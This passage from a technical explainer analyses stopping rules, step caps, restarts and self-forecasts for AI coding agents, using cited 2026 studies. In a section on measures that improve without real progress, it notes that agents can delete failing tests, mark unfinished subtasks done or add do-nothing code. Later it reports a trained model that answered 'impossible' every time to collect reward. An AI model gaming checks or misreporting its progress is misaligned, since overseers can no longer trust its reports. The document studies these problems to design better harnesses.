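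The best combination of model and harness completed 25% of the tasks. Claude Code broke 7.1% of the requirements it had previously met, and Codex broke 4.8%. Mini-SWE-Agent broke 0.24%, but Li and colleagues say the simpler harnesses had low rates because they completed fewer units that they could later break.

One study compared four ways of keeping an agent working on a long task, including "goal modes" that keep the agent on one objective and a system that divides the work among several agents. All four had regressions, averaging 0.13 to 0.36 per run. The system with the most regressions per run also completed the most tasks, 24%, so a single regression is a poor reason to stop an agent.

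A progress measure has to count what currently works. Suppose an agent repeatedly fixes feature A and breaks B, then fixes B and breaks A. A counter that adds one for every repaired test will keep rising, while the number of passing tests stays the same. The harness can catch exact reversals by hashing the project's files after each edit, because a repeated hash means the agent has returned to an earlier version.

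The regression rates may overstate how careless the agents were. The agents could run the tests themselves, but the benchmark didn't tell them when a completed unit had stopped working. A harness that reran all earlier tests after each change and reported new failures would give the agent a chance to fix them, and would also produce the progress measure.

### When the number improves but the work doesn't

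An agent can satisfy any of these measures without making progress. It can delete a failing test, mark unfinished subtasks as complete, or add code that does nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the number of changed lines as a possible measure, but almost any activity will increase that number.

This can happen even when the agent isn't cheating. *FeatureArc* (2026) has coding agents add features to a program in stages and checks each stage with hidden tests. When the agent's own final tests passed, the hidden tests passed only 52.7% of the time. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the hidden pass rate was 52.9% when the agent's tests passed and 47.9% when they failed, so the agent's tests barely predicted whether the hidden tests would pass.

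After a failed stage, 75.5% of passing results were false, meaning that the hidden tests failed, compared with 28.7% after a successful stage. The agents overlooked the earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure and kept building on defective code.

This objection is strong against letting an agent write its own measure, but weaker against using a fixed set of tests that the agent can't edit. The agent can still write code that passes those tests and does nothing else useful. The harness should count how many of the original tests pass, because a count of failures falls when the agent deletes a test.

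The objection also matters less if the harness uses the measure only to decide when to stop. A false improvement then lets a hopeless run continue until it reaches another limit, such as the step cap. If the harness treated the measure as proof of success, it would deliver broken work. For a stopping rule, a measure that misses real progress is more dangerous because it causes the harness to stop runs that should continue. An agent might rule out five possible causes of a bug without making any new test pass, which is a good reason to send a warning before stopping the run.

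### Loops with no cap behind them

A step cap works as a backstop only if the program has one and it covers the loop in question. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks this from the source code, before the agent runs.

The tool reads a project's Python files and records its loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits. It also adds connections that a framework creates implicitly, such as one agent handing work to another. It builds a graph from these and looks for feedback paths, which can lead back to where they started. It keeps the paths that can repeat something costly, such as a model call, or keep adding to the conversation. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole path.

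An agent can run indefinitely even when its code contains a limit. Suppose an agent is capped at ten turns, but an outer loop restarts it whenever an evaluator rejects its work. Each run stays within the cap, but nothing limits the number of restarts. An exit that depends on the model doesn't guarantee a stop either. In Bisheng, one of the projects in the study, a loop calls the model again whenever its reply contains a tool call, so it ends only if the model returns a reply without one.

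Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 projects and found 340 candidate paths. A language model narrowed these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms had working limits that the tool failed to trace, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

Unlimited retries accounted for 17 of the confirmed cases, tool-call loops for 16 and conversations between agents for 14. The other 21 involved workflows that led back to an earlier step, messages that restarted processing, and agents that delegated to or evaluated each other.

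The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but this understates how many agents can run away. When the researchers reviewed extra alerts from two other AI-based methods, they found seven cases that their tool had missed. Two repeat runs of the filter also kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. More importantly, the tool looks only for missing limits, so it doesn't report an agent that makes no progress for 1,000 turns under a cap of 1,000.

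A scan of this kind can still find loops that a repetition detector would miss. When the model returns an empty reply, an assistant published by Nvidia adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts. If the model keeps returning nothing, the conversation grows and the bill rises, but a detector that compares tool calls can't catch the loop because empty replies contain no tool calls.

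## The value of another step: optimal stopping and restarts

A progress test can show that a run has stalled, but not whether it is worth continuing. An agent making slow but real progress on a $5 task may cost more than the task is worth, and a stalled agent may be worth running for another hour if the task is worth $5,000. To decide, a team needs to know the value of finishing the task, the cost of continuing, and the chance that continuing will finish it.

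### The one-step rule

Suppose a team divides its runs into stretches of 20 steps, where a step is one turn. The completion rate of a stretch is the share of runs still going at its start that succeed before its end. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. If *h* is the completion rate of the next stretch, *v* is the value of a success and *c* is the cost of the stretch, the one-step rule is to continue while:

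*h* × *v* > *c*

The table applies the rule to an invented log of 1,000 runs, each on a different task. A stretch costs $2 per run, a success is worth $20, and every run that hasn't succeeded keeps going.

| Steps | Runs still going at the start | Successes | Completion rate | Expected value per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | $8.00 | $5.00 |
| 21–40 | 600 | 180 | 30% | $6.00 | $6.67 |
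| 41–60 | 420 | 42 | 10% | $2.00 | $20.00 |
| 61–80 | 378 | 8 | 2.1% | $0.42 | $94.50 |

The third stretch breaks even, since it costs $2 and returns $2 on average. A cap of 60 steps therefore finishes 42 more tasks than a cap of 40 at no net cost. In the fourth stretch, the team would pay $756 for eight successes worth $160 in total, so the run should stop at 60 steps. If each success were worth $100, the fourth stretch would return an average of $2.12 for $2, and the run should continue.

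The rule leaves out the $6 that a run has spent by step 60, because the team can't get it back either way. The earlier steps matter only as evidence about the completion rate. Counting the money already spent can lead a manager to continue too long or stop too early. A manager who wants to rescue the investment would pay for the fourth stretch and lose another $1.58 per run on average. Another might stop a run that has cost $25 on a $20 task, even if a new test result gives it an even chance of finishing in the next stretch. The team should pay the $2 for that stretch, because it buys $10 of expected value, even though the task will lose money overall.

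The same comparison can guide the choice between caps of 10, 30 and 100 turns in the first section's example. At turn 10, 60 runs are still going, and 20 of them succeed by turn 30. Raising the cap from 10 to 30 therefore uses at most 1,200 more turns, or 60 per additional success. Raising it from 30 to 100 lets the remaining 40 runs continue for up to 70 more turns each, which is 350 turns for each of the 8 additional successes. A cap of 30 is therefore the best of the three if a finished task is worth between 60 and 350 turns.

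*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent's payoff as the value of a solved task minus the cost of the run. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead shrinks the reward for a correct answer by a fixed factor at each step. Both approaches require a forecast of what further work will achieve, and the simplest basis for that forecast is a log of past runs.

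### From a log to a step cap

To build a completion table, a team needs to know the step at which each run either succeeded, as confirmed by an external check, or ended without success. The team can then work out the results for many step limits from one batch of runs. *SWE-smith* (2025), a project that trains coding agents, describes running an agent once with a limit of 75 steps and assuming that a success at step *n* would have been a failure under any limit below *n*.

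The table should count only runs that are still going, because agents can quit early. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-Horizon Scaling* that 66% of runs on AutoLab, a benchmark of research-engineering tasks, ended because the agent stopped, typically after about a third of its time budget. If 200 of the 378 unfinished runs in the invented log had quit by step 60, the eight later successes would have come from the other 178 runs, and the completion rate would be 4.5% instead of 2.1%.

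The cost of a stretch also changes during a run. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2025) points out that each model call normally includes the whole conversation so far, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 210,000 tokens over the first 20 turns and 1,010,000 over turns 41 to 60, almost five times as many. This rising cost is a reason to stop earlier than if every stretch cost $2.

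However, most providers charge much less for text the model has recently read, and ignoring this discount causes the opposite error. *TurnCost* (2026) estimates that when this caching works nearly perfectly, pricing all input at the full rate makes an agent loop appear to cost about 7.1 times as much as it does. At that ratio, a $2 stretch would appear to cost $14.20, and a team would conclude that even the first stretch in the table wasn't worth running. The actual bill is a better source for *c* than a token count multiplied by the list price.

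Late stretches usually contain few successes, so their completion rates are uncertain. With 8 successes in 378 runs, a 95% confidence interval extends from 1.1% to 4.1%. If a success is worth $100, the break-even rate is 2%, and the log can't settle whether the fourth stretch pays. If none of *n* runs succeeds in a stretch, the upper 95% limit on the completion rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ruling out a 10% success rate therefore takes 29 runs without a success, and ruling out a 2% rate takes 149. As with retry limits, the team has to let a sample of runs continue past the current cap to collect this evidence.

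### Measured completion curves

Published data on coding agents shows how much the right cap depends on the model and the task. *AgentStop* (2026) reports run lengths for a small open model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave two models the same seven issues, with five attempts at each and a limit of 30 model calls, and tested the code after every action to find when it first became correct. Gao and Peng ran three 2025 models on 100 issues without a cap and recorded how many turns they took. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gives run lengths for two other benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench.

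| Source | Model or benchmark | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentStop | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Successful runs | None after step 60 |
| Jain and Vedam | GPT-5.6 Luna | First correct code | Calls 4–16 |
| Jain and Vedam | DeepSeek V4 Flash | First correct code | Calls 11–30 |
| Gao and Peng | Claude 4 Sonnet | Middle half of all runs | 44–64 turns |
| Gao and Peng | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Middle half of all runs | 19–45 turns |
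| Gao and Peng | GPT 4.1 | Middle half of all runs | 39–66 turns |
| SWE-Residual | DeepSWE | Middle half of all runs | 102–167 steps |
| SWE-Residual | Terminal-Bench | Middle half of all runs | 15–49 steps |

A cap of 16 calls would have kept all of Luna's successes but lost most of DeepSeek's on the same issues. A cap of 60 steps would suit most Terminal-Bench runs but stop more than three quarters of the DeepSWE runs. A team that handles several kinds of task should therefore make a separate table for each, and rebuild it when the model changes.

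Jain and Vedam also looked for late successes by giving Luna 20 new attempts, of up to 60 calls each, at four issues it had failed to solve within 30 calls. The only success came at call 17. With so few attempts, this result is still consistent with a success rate of up to 13.9% for calls 31 to 60. Seventeen of the 20 attempts stopped after three malformed tool calls in a row.

Gao and Peng capped each model at the 75th percentile of the number of turns it took in uncapped runs, and told it at every turn how many were left. Costs fell by 24% to 68%, with little loss in the share of issues solved. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share rose by about three percentage points, so the reminders probably changed how the agent worked, which you can't predict from a log of uncapped runs.

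Setting the cap at a percentile also leaves out the value of the task. Without a cap, Claude 4 Sonnet cost $585 for the 100 issues, so a 24% saving would be about $140. If each solved issue were worth $50, the cap would save money overall as long as it lost no more than two solved issues. If each were worth $500, losing one would outweigh the saving.

The cheapest strategy began with a low cap and gave each unfinished run one extension. It saved a further 12% to 24% compared with a single cap at the higher level. If the agent didn't know its limit, the two strategies would be identical, because an unfinished run would stop at the same turn under either strategy. The saving must therefore come from the agent's response to a tighter announced deadline.

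### Extra work after a passing test

In the completion table, a run counts as finished when it succeeds, but an agent usually can't tell that its work is correct, so it carries on. Yang and colleagues replayed about 6,000 coding runs and ran hidden tests on the intermediate versions of the code. Qwen3.6-27B, running in the Mini-SWE-Agent harness, issued 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, and these accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of those runs, it then submitted the code it already had when its tests first passed.

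The value of this extra work depends on how often the agent then changes its code and how many successes each change adds, net of the correct versions it breaks. Yang and colleagues measured both after the same code had passed the agent's own tests twice. In SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness, Qwen changed the code in 40% of these runs and gained 0.08 successes per change. More work therefore added about 3.2 percentage points to the success rate, which is worth $0.64 per run if a success is worth $20. In Mini-SWE-Agent, the agent changed its code in only 10% of the runs and gained 0.07 successes per change, which is worth $0.14 per run. DeepSeek V4 Flash broke more code than it repaired, so the extra work had negative value even before subtracting its cost.

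In a test on 386 new runs with Qwen in Mini-SWE-Agent, stopping after the second pass cut costs by 22.8% and the success rate by 1.0 percentage point. At those figures, the rule saves more than it loses unless a solved issue is worth more than about 23 times the cost of an average run. The sample was too small to rule out a loss of more than two points, and a two-point loss would halve that threshold. Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the rule applied.

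A stopping rule with access to the hidden test results would have saved far more, cutting costs for the same model and harness by 75% without losing any successes. Stopping successful runs as soon as their code was correct accounts for 39 percentage points of that saving. The other 36 come from immediately abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded.

### When the next stretch is too short a view

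The one-step rule is optimal if, once a stretch isn't worth its cost, no later stretch is either. Theorists call this the monotone case. The expected gain from continuing for several stretches is the sum, over those stretches, of the chance of reaching each one times (*h* × *v* − *c*). Once a stretch isn't worth its cost, none of these terms is positive, so no plan to continue has a positive expected gain. The calculation of retry limits relied on the same property.

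A task that can't succeed before its last stage breaks the condition. Suppose an agent moves a company's records to a new database in five stages of 20 steps each. The move is useful only when complete, which happens in the fifth stage in 60% of runs. Under the one-step rule, the harness compares an expected value of zero with a cost of $2 and stops before the first step. But the run is worth starting, because all five stages cost $10 and return an expected $12 (60% of $20). After four stages, the case for continuing is much stronger, because the last stage costs $2 and returns an expected $12.

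The remedy is to consider every possible stopping point. The harness should continue if, for any number of further stretches *m*:

*v* × P(success within the next *m* stretches) > expected cost of those stretches

In long software projects, later steps often depend on earlier ones. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which each step builds on the agent's earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but solved the whole task in only 18.5% of attempts. Across the models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. The forecast for the rest of a run should therefore be updated after every step.

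A log that mixes short and long tasks can also break the condition. If a team pooled tasks like those in Terminal-Bench with tasks like those in DeepSWE, successes would probably cluster in the first 50 steps and again after step 100. The one-step rule could stop every unfinished run in the gap between them.

Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have a score instead of a single point of success. For these tasks, *h* is the chance of an improvement in the next stretch and *v* is the value of the average improvement. Zheng and colleagues studied these two factors separately on AutoLab and FrontierSWE, a benchmark of software tasks with a 20-hour limit. After a long spell without progress, an improvement was less likely but no smaller. The size of an improvement depended on headroom, the gap between the run's best score and the level that other runs reach on the task.

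Two runs by the same model on the same task had each gone about 10% of the time budget without improving. The run at 65 points later gained 22.7 more, while the run at 91 gained 1.0. The patience rules from the previous section would have stopped both at the same time. Zheng and colleagues instead stopped runs when the gain expected from their remaining headroom no longer justified the extra time. This method scored 5.9 points higher on AutoLab and 5.4 higher on FrontierSWE than the best simple rules when both used half the full time budget on average. It needs scores from other models on the same task, which most teams have only for recurring work.

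### Restarting: bad luck or a hard task

Instead of giving up, the harness can discard a run and start a new one on the same task. Suppose that every new run has the same chances as the runs in the invented log, whatever happened before, and that the harness restarts until one succeeds. The expected cost of a success depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Cost of 1,000 runs | Successes | Cost per success |
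|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | $2,000 | 400 | $5.00 |
| 40 steps | $3,200 | 580 | $5.52 |
| 60 steps | $4,040 | 622 | $6.50 |

The 20-step cut-off is better, even though the second stretch was profitable when the only alternative was to give up, because a success costs $6.67 in the second stretch and $5 with new runs. Jain and Vedam show that, under a fixed limit, a restart is better exactly when a new run is more likely than the current one to succeed in the remaining steps. With 40 steps left after the first stretch, a new run would succeed 58% of the time, compared with 37% for the current one.

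Suppose instead that the 400 quick successes came from easier tasks, and that no run could finish any of the other 600 within 20 steps. Restarting those 600 for 20 steps would cost $1,200 and produce no successes, instead of the 240 it would produce if the runs had independent chances. Spending the same $1,200 to continue the original runs through their second stretch would produce 180 successes. We can't tell from the original log which case is true, because it has only one run for each task.

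Differences in task difficulty also distort comparisons of run length. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, which makes long runs look like candidates for a restart. But when *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) repeated the comparison within 416 issues that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer on average. Much of the original difference therefore came from harder issues taking longer. The second comparison is imperfect too, because it compares different agents, and the more capable ones may also be more thorough.

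Running each task twice separates luck from difficulty. With a 40% success rate in the first 20 steps, the two explanations predict different results:

| Result of two runs on one task | Independent luck | Fixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 16% | 40% |
| One succeeds | 48% | 0% |
| Neither succeeds | 36% | 60% |

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures where, from 0 for pure luck to 1 for fixed difficulty. If *p* is the overall success rate and *m* is the share of tasks with one success and one failure, then:

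*ρ* = 1 − *m* / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

After one failure, a second run on the same task succeeds with probability *p* × (1 − *ρ*). If 9.6% of tasks have mixed results, *ρ* is 0.8 and the second run has only an 8% chance. Each success would then cost $25 by restarting and $6.67 by continuing. In this log, restarting is more likely than continuing to succeed within the next 20 steps only if *ρ* is below 0.25.

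Most measured values are well above that. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 coding runs in four combinations of model and harness and found correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. *FC-SWE* (2026) reports that a small model solved 27.9% of issues on its first attempt but only 11.6% of the remaining ones on its second, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.58.

Newer models differ from one another. *Multi-step SWE* gave each model four attempts at each of 69 tasks. The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved at least once if all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts had been independent.

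| Model | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 34.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 55.9% |

Three extra attempts nearly tripled the share of tasks that Gemini 4 Argon solved but added less than seven percentage points for Claude Fable 5.1. Restarts therefore make more sense for the model with the lower success rate. They help only if the harness has a check that can identify the successful attempt.

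### Restarts in recorded runs

Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarts by replaying their recorded runs. They stopped some runs after 20,000 tokens and substituted another recorded run on the same task, with one token limit covering both. In 216 of 224 settings, letting the first run continue used fewer tokens, solved more issues, or both, and was worse on neither measure. Seven of the other eight settings were ties. In one typical case with a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of issues, while restarting the half of the runs that looked least promising solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens.

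Difficulty is only part of the reason. A new run also has to explore the code again, with fewer tokens left to finish. Keeping the old run's edits avoids some of this waste. Srinivasan and colleagues cite FailFast-RestartSmart, a system that raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% when each new run could use the previous run's edits. Without the edits, the rate reached only 66.8%.

The case for restarting is stronger after the agent has quit on its own, because there is no active run to lose. Zheng and colleagues found that using the leftover time for a new run added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Restarting active runs that had stopped improving for a while did no better than the tuned simple rules. Saving the best version matters here too, because restarting scored about eight points worse than a single run when the harness returned the last attempt's result rather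 than the best one.

### A restart schedule for unknown run times

If a team knows the distribution of run times and the new runs are independent, one fixed cut-off is optimal. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) credits this result to Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, who also found a schedule for the case where the distribution is unknown. Their sequence from 1993 gives the length of each run as a multiple of some basic unit:

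1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every two runs of one length, the schedule does a run of twice that length. The first seven runs take 12 units, four each for lengths 1, 2 and 4. The schedule divides its time about equally among the lengths it has tried, so a fair share goes to runs close to the best cut-off, whatever that is. If the best fixed cut-off has an expected time of *ℓ*, the schedule's expected time is at most a constant times *ℓ* log *ℓ*. No schedule designed without knowledge of the distribution can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

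With a unit of 20 steps and independent runs, the sequence would cost about $5.16 per success in the invented log, only slightly more than the $5 of the best cut-off. But the choice of unit matters more when the budget is short. Jain and Vedam replayed several versions of the sequence within a budget of 30 calls. With Luna, these versions solved 46% to 67% of the issues, compared with 83% for a single uninterrupted run. With DeepSeek, they solved none, because every run ended before the point at which DeepSeek had its first success.

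Jain and Vedam prove with two examples that no single cut-off can work for every agent. If a run always succeeds one call after the cut-off, restarting prevents every success. If a run either succeeds exactly at the cut-off or never does, restarting can only help, provided there is time for a second run. In their data, a 16-call cut-off raised Luna's success rate by 2.29 points, entirely because of one failed attempt at one issue. The same cut-off lowered DeepSeek's from 69% to 26%.

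The guarantee also assumes that the task is possible. If no run can succeed, *ℓ* is infinite and the sequence goes on forever, so an agent that uses it still needs a limit on total spending.

### A limit for the first run

A team without logs can borrow a rule from the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski has to choose each day between renting skis and buying them. For an agent, each step is like a day's rent, and handing the task to a person who will certainly finish it is like buying the skis. The rule is to stop the agent and hand the task over once the agent has spent as much as the person would cost.

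Suppose a person would charge $20 to do the task, and the team stops the agent once it has spent $20. If the agent finishes after spending $6, the team pays $6, the least it could have paid. If the agent never finishes, the team pays $20 for the agent and $20 for the person, when giving the person the task at the start would have cost only $20. The team therefore never pays more than twice the lowest possible amount.

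No other fixed limit has a better guarantee. With a $10 limit, a run that would have finished just after the limit costs $30 in total, about three times the lowest possible cost. With a $30 limit, a hopeless run costs $50 in total, two and a half times the lowest possible cost.

Protecting against the worst case this way costs more than using a cap based on data. At $0.10 a step, the rule allows 200 steps. If no run in the invented log succeeded after step 80, the average cost per task would be $16.64, including the person's fee for unfinished tasks. A 60-step cap would reduce it to $11.60. The difference grows with the person's fee, because a $200 fee would allow 2,000 steps. The rule therefore works best as a temporary limit until the team has enough runs for a completion table.

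In the closest measured case, a larger model takes over the work instead of a person. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) used recorded runs to simulate a system that starts with a small model and switches to a large one if the small model fails or runs out of time. The system used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than the large model alone and solved as many issues. Choosing the model in advance from human ratings of each issue's difficulty would have saved only slightly more, 17.9%. The factor-of-two guarantee doesn't strictly apply, because the large model can fail too. The large model also starts again from the original code, so difficult issues take longer. Zhou and colleagues recommend the method mainly for work that nobody is waiting for.

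## The agent's own forecast of whether it will finish

A completion table uses only the step number, so it gives every run at step 40 the same chance of success. The agent has much more information, since it has read the code, seen the errors and formed a plan. One proposal is therefore to ask the agent at every turn how much more it needs to finish, and to let it answer that the task is impossible.

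In the discount example, an agent that has traced the bug to four files might forecast six to ten more turns. An agent that can't reach its database might report on turn 3 that the test can't pass. A completion table can't tell these runs apart that early. The forecast also needs no logs or extra model. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that a separate predictor would have to reconstruct information the agent already has.

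### How BAGEN scores a forecast

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in *BAGEN*, short for "budget-aware agent". They used five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) and four environments:

| Environment | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto their targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens |
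| SWE-bench | Fix real software issues | Tokens, based on the median run |
| Warehouse | Manage a company's stock and cash for about five months | Money, time and storage space |

The test has four steps:

1. The agent works on a task without a budget limit, while the researchers record each turn, its cost and the outcome.
2. They replay the recording to the same model up to a certain turn, then add the total budget and the amount used so far.
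3. The model forecasts a range for the remaining cost or answers "impossible".
4. The researchers compare the forecast with what happened in the rest of the recording.

For a run that succeeds, a range from *L* to *H* scores zero if it misses the true remaining cost, *R*. Otherwise it scores:

max(0, 1 − (*H* − *L*) / *R*)

If the run needs another 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. A forecast of 600 to 900 scores zero because it doesn't include 1,000, and a forecast of 400 to 1,500 scores zero because it is too wide to be useful.

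### Optimism and late alarms

Models that complete more tasks don't reliably make better forecasts. The correlation between task success and forecast quality was only about 0.35. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most issues, Gemini was the best at judging whether a run would succeed, and GPT-5.2 gave the most accurate cost ranges. Even GPT-5.2's ranges contained the true cost only 44% of the time.

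In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Some of the late drop may only reflect the shrinking budget. The prompt states the budget and the amount used, and almost any unfinished task looks impossible with 5% of the tokens left. If so, the model is responding to the short budget and has not detected that its approach is failing, so an extension would remove the reason to stop.

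Forecasts made before the work starts have the same bias. Bai and colleagues had eight models inspect the code for 500 software issues and then forecast their own token use. All eight underestimated it, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39. Part of this error is unavoidable. The most expensive of four runs on the same issue typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and a forecast based only on the issue can't predict which of those runs will occur.

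Asking for a probability of success doesn't solve the problem either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave partial runs on 100 software tasks to a second agent built on the same model and asked it how likely each run was to succeed. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen successful run received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. Pure guessing would score 50%.

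| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | Separation at three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 52% |

Claude's confidence fell about equally over the course of successful and failed runs, so the decline is weak evidence that it was becoming aware of failure. Average confidence in the two groups stayed within five points. By the last check, Claude's forecasts were too pessimistic on average and still barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

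A team can use its logs to correct the agent's average forecast. If Gemini forecasts a 67% chance of success on average but succeeds 22% of the time, the team can use 22% instead. This can change the decision under the one-step rule. Suppose finishing the run would cost another $6 and a success is worth $20. At 67%, the expected value is $13.40, so the run should continue. At 22%, it is $4.40, so the run should stop. The correction can't identify which runs will succeed.

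### Stopping on "impossible"

Lin and colleagues also calculated that if the harness had ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible", it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False-abort rate per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
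| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 are at opposite ends of the table, and which is better depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose that 40 of 100 runs fail at a cost of $5 each, and that the 4.2-point loss belongs to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-point loss to Opus, as their false-abort rates suggest. GPT-5.2's pattern would save $128 and lose 4.2 successes, while Opus's would save $56 and lose 1.6. GPT-5.2's is better if a success is worth less than about $28, and Opus's is better between about $28 and $35. Above that, using neither forecast is better. Larger savings don't always come with many more false aborts, though, since Gemini saved twice as much as Opus with only a slightly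 higher false-abort rate.

The false-abort rates count single forecasts, but one false alarm is enough to end a run. GPT-5.2's published rate in Warehouse is 13.8%, which is its 176 false alarms divided by all 1,280 forecasts, ten for each of 128 runs. Only 64 of those runs had a reachable target, so all the false alarms came from them. At ten forecasts per run, the alarms must have been spread over at least 18 runs, so stopping at the first alarm would have wrongly ended at least 28% of the runs with a reachable target.

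The rates also depend heavily on how Lin and colleagues built the Warehouse environment. It has no natural point of success, so they drew cash targets and resource limits at random and made half of the runs fail. Warehouse produced 545 of the study's 562 false alarms.

SWE-bench is a better guide for coding agents, and its results are encouraging. None of the five models raised a false alarm in its 512 sampled forecasts, and the rule saved between 7% and 51% of the tokens on failed runs. But Opus had only 46 successful runs, so its true false-abort rate could still be as high as about 6% per run. The sample also left out many turns of the longer runs, whereas a live rule would check every turn.

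### What training changed

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make forecasts for an easier version of Sokoban with one box. Before training, it judged feasibility correctly in 25.5% of cases. Training on 794 worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had most of the ability and needed to learn how to express it.

The ranges improved much less. At first they contained the actual token use in 10.5% of the solvable cases. Training the model on examples, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded good forecasts, raised this to 47%, and the ranges' midpoints were typically off by 28%. Other versions of the model covered more than 90% of cases, but only by giving ranges up to 2,000 tokens wide on a task with a budget of 2,500.

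After reinforcement learning without the worked examples, the model answered "impossible" every time, which earned a small reward whenever the task was impossible. On a test set split evenly between possible and impossible cases, this gives 50% accuracy and identifies every impossible case. Used as a stopping rule, it would abort every run at the first check.

The gains also carried over poorly to other tasks. Models trained on one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when tested on another. Training on SWE-bench itself produced 29% accuracy, and none of the ranges contained the true cost. The 90% figure comes from a small puzzle, so teams shouldn't expect it from a coding agent.

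Teaching an agent to work within a budget is a separate goal from teaching it to forecast whether it will finish. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that see their remaining budget in the text of each observation but don't have to predict how much they will need. Their learned behaviour carried over to budgets they hadn't met in training.

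### From replay to live work

In *BAGEN*, the forecasts had no effect on the runs. The savings also exclude the cost of forecasting at every turn, which can be large if the agent investigates first. In a study by Bai and colleagues, forecasting with GPT-5.2 cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, but with two older Claude models it cost more than twice as much as the task. Many of the runs in *BAGEN* were also short. Opus averaged about 2 turns on Search-R1, 5 on Sokoban and 12 on SWE-bench, so the results are weak evidence about runs of several hundred turns.

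An earlier paper, *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), tested stopping agents during a run, using weaker models and simulated household tasks such as finding a bowl and looking at it under a lamp. In one version, the prompt told the agent that it could exit. In another, the same model answered a separate yes-or-no question after each step about whether to stop. A combined version ended the run only if the agent confirmed the separate check's decision to stop.

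| Model | No early exit | Agent may exit | Separate check | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% success, 19 steps | 61%, 14 steps | 70%, 13 steps | 81%, 17 steps |
| Mistral 24B | 58% success, 26 steps | 31%, 17 steps | 58%, 21 steps | 58%, 26 steps |

Permission to exit lowered these two models' success rates by 15 and 27 percentage points, far more than the losses in *BAGEN*'s replays. The exit instruction changes when the agent stops and also how it works, and a replay can't capture the second effect. The separate check reduced success much less on the household tasks, but in simulated science experiments it cut Mistral's success rate from 16% to 3%. Requiring both signals preserved success on the household tasks but lost most of the reduction in steps. Current models may do better, but a live rule will probably perform differently from its replay.

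### Training a model to stop when it knows enough

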